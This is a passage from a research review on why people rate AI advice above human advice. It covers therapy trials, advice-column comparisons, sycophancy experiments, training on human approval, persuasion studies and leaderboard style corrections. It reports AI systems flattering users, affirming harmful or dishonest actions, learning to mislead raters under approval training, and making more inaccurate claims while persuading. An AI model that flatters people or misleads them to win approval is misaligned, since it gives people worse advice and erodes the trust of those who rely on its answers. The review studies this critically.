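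Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that average scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from about 40 to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with feedback from a therapist. The researchers found no measurable difference between the two groups in symptoms, side effects or how participants felt about their relationship with whoever wrote the feedback. Before the trial, about three quarters of participants had expected better results from a human. Some who unknowingly received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well.

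The trial was too small to show that AI feedback is as good as a therapist's. If the six groups were similar in size, about 88 people received feedback from each source. Assuming final scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin of error on the 2-point difference would be about 3.5 points either way. A therapist's feedback could then improve scores by up to about 5.5 points more than AI feedback, which is large compared with the total improvement of 12 to 14 points. The program's exercises, rather than the feedback, may also have produced most of the improvement. The researchers plan a larger trial to test whether the two kinds of feedback are equivalent.

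What participants had been told about the source made no measurable difference either. This suggests that the label penalty in people's ratings need not carry over to their symptoms. But the deception may not have worked well. When participants guessed the source after treatment, most leaned towards AI, including many who'd had a therapist. On average, only those who had a therapist and had been told so leaned towards a human, and even they were unsure. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about people who are confident that a human is helping them.

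The feedback also only supplemented a fixed program, whereas in a whole session the therapist has to decide what to ask next. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research by Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and colleagues in which 65 students with mild or moderate distress each had a 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. A second AI model monitored the conversation and signaled when the chatbot should move to the next stage. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which researchers also use to assess human therapists.

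The scale runs to 66 points, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners across 18 earlier studies. It did not differ significantly from the humans in the six best of those studies. The comparison is indirect because the humans had different clients and different raters. The graduate students also knew they were scoring an AI, and they used a scale designed for audio or video recordings.

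The chatbot outscored the human practitioners on general skills such as empathy and validation, but it had more trouble identifying a client's key beliefs, guiding the client to discover things for themselves and adapting the treatment to the person. Comparisons of single replies mostly measure the general skills. Herbener adds that even this scale may miss chatbots' tendency to affirm too much, when a therapist often needs to challenge a client's beliefs.

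## Personal advice and the appeal of being told you are right

People who ask for personal advice usually have a stake in the answer. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister may hope to hear that the sister was wrong, even if a less welcome answer would help more. Most raters in blinded comparisons have no such stake, because they are reading about somebody else's problem.

### ChatGPT and ten advice columnists

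Howe, Fay and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4 and professional columnists in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023). They drew five questions at random from each of ten well-known columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners, Ask a Manager and The Ethicist. In June 2023 they gave the 50 questions to GPT-4, each in a new session, without asking it to be empathetic. They considered this a fairer test of empathy than the comparison with physicians on the medical forum, who had written briefly and mostly about medical facts.

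Each of 404 people read one question with ChatGPT's answer and a columnist's, and judged which answer was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better overall. ChatGPT's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, so length could have decided the result. For a second survey, of 401 people, the researchers told ChatGPT to write fewer words than the columnist had, and its new answers averaged 143 words.

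ChatGPT won on every quality in both surveys. The paper presents the preference rates in a chart, and its test statistics imply roughly these figures:

| Quality | ChatGPT at full length | ChatGPT at the columnists' length |
|---|---|---|
| More complete | 81% | 77% |
| More balanced | 79% | 75% |
| More helpful | 78% | 74% |
| Better | 77% | 73% |
| More empathetic | 76% | 69% |

The figures for the first survey may be a few points too low, because the same calculation gives 75% for another result that the paper reports as 77%. When raters chose the "better" answer, ChatGPT led by at least 1.2 Bradley-Terry units with full-length answers and by about 1.0 with answers of matched length.

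The second survey therefore rules out length as the main reason for the preference. Even when ChatGPT's answers were no longer than the columnists', raters found them more complete, so they must have been responding to what the answers covered or how ChatGPT organized it. ChatGPT's lead in empathy shrank the most, perhaps because it dropped sympathetic phrases to save words. The survey doesn't rule out that raters preferred ChatGPT's style.

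Prejudice about the source is also an unlikely explanation. Participants judged both answers before learning that a computer had written one of them. When they then tried to identify it, 54% were correct in the first survey and 49% in the second, and neither figure differs reliably from chance.

Even so, 77% of participants in the first survey and 85% in the second said they would want a human to answer their own questions. Howe and colleagues suggest that more people might have accepted a computer's advice if they had known which answer was the computer's, as may have happened in the ethics-column experiment.

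Columnists have to entertain thousands of other readers as well as advise the person who asked, and a witty reply may entertain them better than a thorough one. Miss Manners, for example, is known for dry, formal put-downs. A 40-word joke in a 142-word reply leaves about 100 words for advice. The surveys asked about balance, completeness, empathy and helpfulness, and a joke that mocks the asker does little to improve a reply's rating on any of them. The columnists may therefore be a weak human comparison for private advice. They are skilled writers, and might have written kinder and fuller answers in a private letter.

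### Raters who give advice at work

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked raters directly whether each reply to a Reddit post was trying to please. The 50 posts came from a self-discipline forum with more than two million members. For each post, the researchers compared the top-voted comment, another highly voted comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters included teachers, human resources staff, coaches and counselors. The researchers call them experts but acknowledge that the term may not strictly apply.

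The raters didn't know who had written the replies. They scored each reply from 1 to 7 on six statements. Five were about good qualities, such as being effective, supportive or tailored to the person. The sixth was that the reply "feels more focused on pleasing the individual than offering objective guidance."

Both AI models beat the top-voted comments on the five good qualities and in an overall ranking. The result for the sixth statement is harder to interpret. One passage in the paper describes the AI replies as better than the human ones on every dimension, which should mean that they seemed less intent on pleasing. Another describes them as rated higher on all six, which would mean that they seemed more intent on pleasing.

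The comparison between the two AI models is clearer. Raters found GPT-4o slightly more intent on pleasing than GPT-5 and scored it slightly higher on nearly everything else. This is consistent with pleasing replies winning approval, but the differences were small, and a more encouraging reply may also be better advice for someone struggling to get out of bed.

The raters ranked the replies twice, first by overall effectiveness and then by how much they would help over the next few months. The gap between the AI replies and the Reddit comments was wider in the second ranking. This is some evidence against flattery as the main explanation, because if the AI's advantage had been only immediate appeal, thinking about the longer term should have reduced it. However, the raters were predicting the benefits, and nobody followed the advice.

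Kumar and colleagues then tried to improve the human comments, using 25 of the posts and 49 new raters. In one version, an AI looked for gaps in the top-voted comment and filled them. In another, the AI changed the comment based only on suggestions from the first group of raters. The new raters compared these with two edited versions of GPT-4o's reply. The gap-filled human comment came first for overall effectiveness, and the version based on the raters' suggestions came last.

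The two versions started from the same comments, but the first averaged 317 words and the second 120. The longer version presumably also gave more complete advice, so either its length or its content could explain its success. Edits based on the raters' suggestions made replies seem less like attempts to please, but didn't consistently make raters prefer them.

### Preferred despite sounding less human

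Raters can prefer an AI's answer without mistaking it for a person's. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues paired AI answers with real ones from Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The questions covered many subjects besides personal advice. For each of 134 pairs, 100 university students said which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would be more inclined to like or endorse. A majority judged the AI's answer less human-like in 93.3% of the pairs, but a majority preferred it in 60.4% (95% confidence interval, 52.0% to 68.3%).

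The students largely agreed about which answer they preferred, with an average kappa of 0.67 between pairs. The 60.4% therefore reflects a mix of questions where the AI's answer was clearly more popular and questions where the human's was, rather than a slight leaning towards the AI on every question.

The students answered both questions on the same page, so one judgment may have influenced the other. The researchers had also collected both popular and unpopular human answers, so some of those compared with the AI's were probably weak. But the result shows that people can prefer an answer even when it seems artificial to them.

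The appeal of the AI answers also didn't depend on long explanations. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI remove over-explained passages from AI answers, the revised answers won 67.4% of their comparisons with human ones. That was more than the original answers won, though the increase could be due to chance. In tests with one model, the revision made answers about 29% shorter.

### How often AI models take the asker's side

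None of these comparisons varied whether the answer agreed with the asker. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) did, and it is the closest test of whether people approve of bad personal advice. It first measures how often AI models side with the person asking, and then how that affects people.

The researchers gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers three sets of material. The first contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether they were in the wrong. In every post, readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as pretending to have sent documents earlier.

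On average, the models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. For the ordinary requests, the human rate was 39%. The paper describes the models' 48% lead on these requests as the difference from the human rate, so it seems to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The models also affirmed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions.

One of the forum posts came from someone who found no trash bins in a park and left bags of trash hanging from a tree branch. A human reader answered that visitors are expected to take their trash home from parks without bins. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

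On the forum posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero because the study used only posts where readers had blamed the writer. A coin toss would also have favored about half of these writers. The 51% shows that the models often disagreed with the forum. Showing that they favor the writer would also require knowing how often they blame people the forum had cleared.

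Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the methods more fully in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. GPT-4o classified the replies to the ordinary requests, and the main results include only those that clearly affirmed the action or clearly did not. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 requests. The other replies were neutral or affirmed the action only by implication, and human checkers often disagreed about how to tell these two kinds apart. When the researchers counted these replies in other ways, the models still affirmed people much more often than humans did.

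The human answers are another difficulty. Only 39 of the 3,027 came from professional columnists, all from Howe and colleagues' collection, and the rest were popular Reddit comments. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that Reddit users tend to be argumentative, which would make any polite adviser look sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues report similar results for the forum posts when paid online workers judged them instead, which partly answers this objection.

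Maier and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison. Participants had to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with another participant. The researchers truthfully told participants which one they were talking to. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. It never challenged a plan outright, and the humans did so in only 3% of conversations.

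So an AI can be much more affirming than people who aren't on Reddit. Part of the difference may come from effort. The human advisers wrote an average of 65 words per conversation and ChatGPT wrote 525, which gave it more chances to say something approving. The humans were also strangers recruited online, and a friend or counselor might have been more supportive, or more willing to object.

### What happened when an AI took people's side

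Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. For the first two, they chose four dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. They used GPT-4o's replies as the affirming versions. For the disapproving versions, they had GPT-4o rewrite those replies in the same style, using the arguments of the Reddit comment that had blamed the writer. The two versions therefore differed mainly in whether they supported the writer.

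Each participant imagined being the writer of one post and read one reply. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, and rated the reply.

The third experiment used participants' own conflicts. The researchers selected 800 people who remembered a dispute much like one of four examples, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business. Each person discussed the dispute with GPT-4o for eight rounds. For half of them, the researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and for the other half as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The affirming version took the user's side about as often as OpenAI's ordinary models did when given the same conversations.

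The table shows how much the affirming replies changed the average rating, compared with the disapproving ones. The ratings used scales of about seven points, and all the differences are statistically significant.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
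| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the affirming replies higher and trusted their source more, but those replies left them more certain that they had been right and less willing to repair the conflict. In their messages to the other person, about 75% of those who read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an affirming one.

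The effects were smaller in the live chats than in the imagined conflicts, probably because people already had firm opinions about their own disputes. The published percentages imply that willingness to make amends averaged about 4.4 out of 7 after an affirming chat and 4.9 after a disapproving one. Participants rated the quality of the disapproving chats at about 5 out of 7, so they didn't reject an adviser outright for telling them they were wrong.

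In the live chats, the affirming AI encouraged users to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving AI did. People may not notice this omission because they don't see the advice they could have received. In written comments, 7% of the people who talked to the affirming AI described it as objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8% who said this about the disapproving AI.

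### Tone and source labels did not remove the effect

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in two tones, one neutral and machine-like and the other informal and warm, like a message from a close friend. The tone made no detectable difference to how right participants thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends, which suggests that a friendly manner does not explain the results.

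A warmer tone had almost no effect on participants' opinion of the reply either, apart from a modest effect on trust in the adviser's integrity. Participants gave higher quality ratings to replies that took their side, but not to replies that sounded warmer. This result is useful for studying style because most comparisons of AI and human answers can't separate the effect of a warm tone from that of a favorable verdict. But it covers only one aspect of style, and the replies didn't differ in the ways that AI and human answers usually do, such as in structure and completeness.

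In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Participants rated the quality of supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher and trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points more. Yet affirming replies changed participants' opinion of the conflict by about the same amount under either label.

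*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for warnings. People had eight-turn chats with an AI that was instructed to treat their actions as justified. Warning labels changed how they saw the AI, but not how much it influenced them. Someone who gives an AI a low rating may therefore still be influenced by what it says, which makes ratings an even poorer guide to the effects of advice.

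### Whether the preferred advice was worse

The evidence that people preferred worse advice is strongest for the imagined conflicts. Reddit readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but participants who received affirming replies read that they were in the right. The Reddit readers could have been wrong, however, and four dilemmas are a small sample. The researchers also chose cases where GPT-4o disagreed with the readers.

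The live chats are more realistic, but they are weaker evidence of the advice's quality. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. The AI took its assigned side whatever the person told it, so it told some people who had behaved well that they had behaved badly. An apology is also not always the right outcome, for example when someone has excluded a bully from a party. Neither version of the AI was a good adviser, so the chats show only that people prefer an adviser who always supports them to one who always blames them.

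The experiments also lacked a neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues report that this condition was hard to create because participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference arose because affirming replies made people more stubborn, and how much because disapproving replies made them more apologetic.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral AI that presents several perspectives without taking sides, and two of its studies add an AI that challenges the user. The paper reports that, over time, sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying. This outcome is different from unwillingness to apologize, but it suggests that agreement can do harm even when compared with an AI that doesn't scold the user.

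Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people AI replies to conflicts at work or in private life. The replies ranged from critical, through neutral and mildly supportive, to effusive praise. Participants trusted the AI more and saw it as more competent as support increased, but both ratings fell when the flattery became excessive. An adviser who wants approval would therefore do best to agree politely and avoid obvious praise. Polite agreement may also be the hardest kind of flattery for a rater to notice.

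Finally, in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people read the advice and shortly afterwards said what they would do. In the lottery experiment, participants instead made a decision that would cost them money if they won. They rated ChatGPT's advice much higher than the human advisers', by about 0.9 standard deviations for quality, but the advice had no clear effect on how much they gave to charity. Average donations were £25.80 after advice from ChatGPT, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice, differences that could easily be due to chance.

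Maier and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had little effect because it adapted to the person it was advising. When they asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the chats, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Following the user's lead does little damage when the user's plan is reasonable, such as keeping part of their own prize, but it matters much more when the user is about to send a cruel message.

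### Flattering the asker and pleasing an onlooker

Cheng and colleagues showed that people can rate worse advice more highly. But their experiments compared two kinds of AI reply, so they don't show why raters prefer AI answers to human ones. Flattery can explain that preference only if the AI takes the asker's side more often than the humans it is compared with, and raters like answers that do this. There is good evidence that AI sides with askers more often than Reddit users do, but much less that raters like it, because in most blinded comparisons the rater isn't the person asking.

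Onlookers gain nothing when an answer flatters someone else. Suppose a man writes that he refused to attend his brother's wedding because the invitation arrived late. An answer that calls his reaction understandable may comfort him, but a rater may well think he behaved childishly and prefer one that criticizes him for it. Commenters on r/AmITheAsshole often criticize the person who posted, and in all 2,000 posts that the researchers selected, the top comment condemned the writer.

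Raters outside the conversation may like an answer for different reasons than the asker would. They may like it because it agrees with their own opinion of the case, which may be hard on the asker. They may also like it because it seems fair to everyone, or because it shows the kindness they would want to show in reply. Each of these reasons can mislead a rater, but none of them is sycophancy towards the asker. An AI that had learned only to agree with whoever was talking to it would have no special advantage with these raters.

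The advice-column survey results also fit poorly with flattery as the explanation for ChatGPT's lead. Flattery should raise an answer's score for empathy more than for completeness, and should lower its score for balance by making the answer one-sided. But ChatGPT's lead was smaller for empathy than for balance or completeness. This is only moderate evidence, because raters who like an answer tend to score it highly on everything.

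In the live chats, being told they were right raised people's ratings of quality by 0.46 points, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 59% of the time, a randomly chosen person who talked to the affirming AI would give a higher rating than one who talked to the disapproving AI. This corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.37, compared with about 1.0 for ChatGPT against the columnists at equal length.

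The 0.37 comes from people with a personal stake, and from a contrast between constant support and constant blame. Flattery would probably have a smaller effect on an uninvolved rater comparing two ordinary answers. The 0.37 is only roughly comparable to ChatGPT's lead over the columnists, because one comes from separate ratings and the other from side-by-side choices. Still, the comparison suggests that flattery explains at most part of that lead.

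The distinction is less clear when raters imagine being the asker. Participants in the first two experiments by Cheng and colleagues only imagined having the conflict, but affirming replies raised their ratings of quality at least as much as in the live chats. Imagining being the asker was apparently enough to make agreement appealing. Some blinded comparisons, including the one in which laypeople rated the medical forum's replies, also told participants to imagine being the asker. Other raters may do this without being told to, especially when the problem resembles one of their own.

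Onlookers' ratings can also miss the harm that flattery does to real users. When a man asks about a quarrel with his brother, an uninvolved rater may notice that the answer never mentions the brother's side, but the man may find it fair and come back for more. A chatbot could therefore get high ratings from onlookers and still give bad advice to people who ask about their own quarrels, particularly in a long conversation where it can adapt to them.

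Researchers could separate the two kinds of appeal by recruiting pairs of people who are in a dispute, such as roommates who disagree about cleaning. One roommate would describe the problem, and an AI and a human adviser would each write an answer. Both roommates and several uninvolved people would then choose between the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the AI wins by flattering the asker, askers should choose its answers most often and their roommates least often. If it wins because its advice is more complete or considerate, all three groups should choose its answers at similar rates. The researchers could also ask a month later whether the roommates had settled the dispute.

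## How training on human approval changes what raters prefer

People reward flattery, among many other things, when they judge answers. Developers train chatbots on such judgments, so AI answers may win blinded comparisons simply because training prepared the models for them.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Raters can't check every part of an answer, so they rely on features that usually accompany quality. Long answers often cover more, and confident ones often come from people who know the subject. These features can affect ratings more than accuracy does. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

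Developers train the reward model only on raters' choices, so it rewards the shortcuts as well as the quality. *From Lists to Emojis* describes a preference for lists, links, bold type and emojis, and reports that biased examples created a significant bias even when they made up less than 1% of the data.

Training then makes the rewarded features more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of this step, in which the developer raises the model's reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. The new probability of each answer is:

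New probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. In an invented example, a model gives long answers 20% of the time and short ones otherwise. Raters choose the long answer in 62% of pairs, so the reward model scores long answers 0.5 higher. Training multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.5β), so the share of long answers rises to 29% when β is 1, 65% when β is 4, and 97% when β is 10.

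The effect on quality depends on which answers had the feature before training. If long answers were right 70% of the time and short ones 50%, training with β = 4 raises the overall share of right answers from 54% to 63%, even though nobody checked the facts. If both were right equally often, accuracy stays the same.

Now suppose the user holds a false belief and training rewards agreeing with it. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training agrees 65% of the time afterwards, and its share of right answers falls from 80% to 35%. The same procedure and mild preference that improve answers to one kind of question make these answers much less accurate.

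Shapira and colleagues prove that a feature becomes more common exactly when the formula gives answers with it more weight, on average, than answers without it. When training optimizes weakly for reward, this means that answers with the feature have a higher average reward. When training optimizes strongly, a few answers with extremely high rewards can make a feature more common even if its average reward is low. The effect is small if the original model almost never produces the feature, because training has little to amplify. In tests with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in reward were common and predicted whether a model became more or less sycophantic.

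### Raters who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to show this happening with real raters. They had a small language model answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers. A second model wrote short computer programs. They trained both models on stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training without telling them which were which.

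For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two unnamed AI models. For the programs, the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Change in approval of all answers |
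|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were correct only slightly more often. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

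The raters had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, too little time to read it all. Even before the model was trained on human approval, they misjudged more than 40% of the reading answers, when guessing would have produced 50% errors. Clinicians with time to check a reply in their own field should be harder to mislead.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and experiments and concluded that major bugs may account for much of its result. The bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

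The percentages in the table are therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of approval training. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. But these experiments no longer help much in determining whether that incentive has a large effect or hardly any.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

An episode at OpenAI is better evidence that approval can rise while behavior gets worse. In late April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

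OpenAI had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers.

Before the release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

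The trial shows that a company can run a large preference test, get a favorable result, and release a model that it soon judges to be worse. Cheng and colleagues later found a similar pattern in controlled experiments, where people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side. Because the trial compared two versions of an AI, it doesn't show why people prefer AI answers to those of experts.

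OpenAI's explanation is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the new reward. OpenAI also notes that user feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The main reward signal had apparently limited sycophancy before the update, so training on approval need not make a model sycophantic if developers also reward other things.

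Developers sometimes optimize more directly for raters' preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies with more models on the site tend to have higher top scores. A company that enters many models and promotes the best one is selecting for whatever voters like, but companies that release many models may also be better at building them.

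### More claims, true or not

Researchers have also trained AI to change people's minds, which lets them measure how accuracy changes when AI is trained to influence people's reactions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models. They measured how far each person's opinion moved on a 100-point scale and used AI, validated against professional fact-checkers, to assess 466,769 claims the models made.

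In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, a Llama model wrote at least 12 replies, and the researchers sent the one the reward model scored highest. In another condition, they trained Llama to imitate successful conversations. They also compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that were thought to be the same size but had received different training from OpenAI.

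| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama replies chosen by a reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Llama trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

The first row gives the clearest evidence because the researchers controlled the selection themselves. Accuracy fell slightly there and more in the last row, but OpenAI has not described the training behind that larger drop in detail, so it is unclear whether approval training caused it.

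False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The more persuasive models made more claims of every kind, and a model that produces many claims quickly seems to get more of them wrong. Completeness would work the same way. Rewarding the amount of information without checking it is enough to increase errors, even if nobody rewards the errors themselves.

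Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did, so neither low effort nor lack of skill among the humans explains its lead.

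The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight more hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

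The limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, but their ratings of feeling understood by only about 7. Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when more of the claims were false.

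These results suggest that the length confound reflects more than a fondness for long text. People responded to the arguments and information in the extra words, but they responded about equally to accurate and inaccurate ones. In the advice-column surveys, by contrast, ChatGPT kept most of its lead when its answers were no longer than the columnists', so length can't explain every preference for AI.

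Some of the AI's influence on opinions remained five to ten months later, so it was not just a momentary effect of being overwhelmed by text. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points, while the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4 points and was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, people who had chatted with an AI gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had chatted with professional fundraisers.

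### Removing style from the score

The operators of preference leaderboards have tried to separate what an answer says from how it looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that created Chatbot Arena, describes how they did this by adding terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + γz)))

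z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The number γ, estimated from the votes together with the scores, measures how strongly length is associated with winning. Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes a 20-word difference count more between short answers than between long ones.

Suppose that raters compare an AI's answers with an expert's in two equally large sets of questions. In the first set, the answers are the same length and the AI wins 60% of the time. In the second, the AI writes 200 words and the expert 100, and the AI wins 70%. The calculation runs as follows:

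| | Equal length | AI twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Preference rate for the AI | 60% | 70% |
| Score gap, ln(P / (1 − P)) | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| z | 0 | 0.33 |
| Part of the gap credited to length | 0 | 0.44 |
| Part credited to the AI | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Here γ is 0.44 divided by 0.33, or about 1.3. The AI won 65% of all comparisons, but its style-controlled preference rate is 60%.

Raters may simply like longer answers, in which case the correction is right. Or they may not care about length at all, and the AI may have used its extra 100 words to say which symptoms need urgent care. In the second case the votes would be the same, so the model would still attribute 0.44 of the gap to length, and the correction would remove the credit for the most useful part of the answer. A regression on votes can't distinguish the two cases, because the warning appears only in the longer answers.

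The same problem affects the real leaderboard. LMSYS controlled for length, lists, headings and bold type, and found that length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists. When they left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 because it then included some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length can likewise include some of the effect of reasoning or completeness, and LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation may be both longer and better.

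After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These shifts are consistent with small models having learned to look better than they were, but they don't prove it.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes similar patterns on another leaderboard. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought.

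Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has since begun adjusting its rankings for emojis and tone as well. After the adjustment, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customized for the site fell in the ranking. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke. For those users, a rude tone is part of the answer's quality, and adjusting for tone would remove it.

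Statistical control is safest for features of an answer that no sensible rater could care about. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site corrected in May 2026 for a tendency to favor the answer on the left in one kind of comparison. An answer's position can't make it more useful, so this correction doesn't hide any real difference in quality.

### Literary passages without the chatbot's usual style

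Chatbots have a recognizable default style. If raters prefer AI writing because of that style, they should like it less when the style is removed. An experiment in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) comes close to testing this.

Researchers asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers received $75 per passage and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style.

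For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o, training it further on that author's complete books but leaving out the original passages that the human writers' texts were based on.

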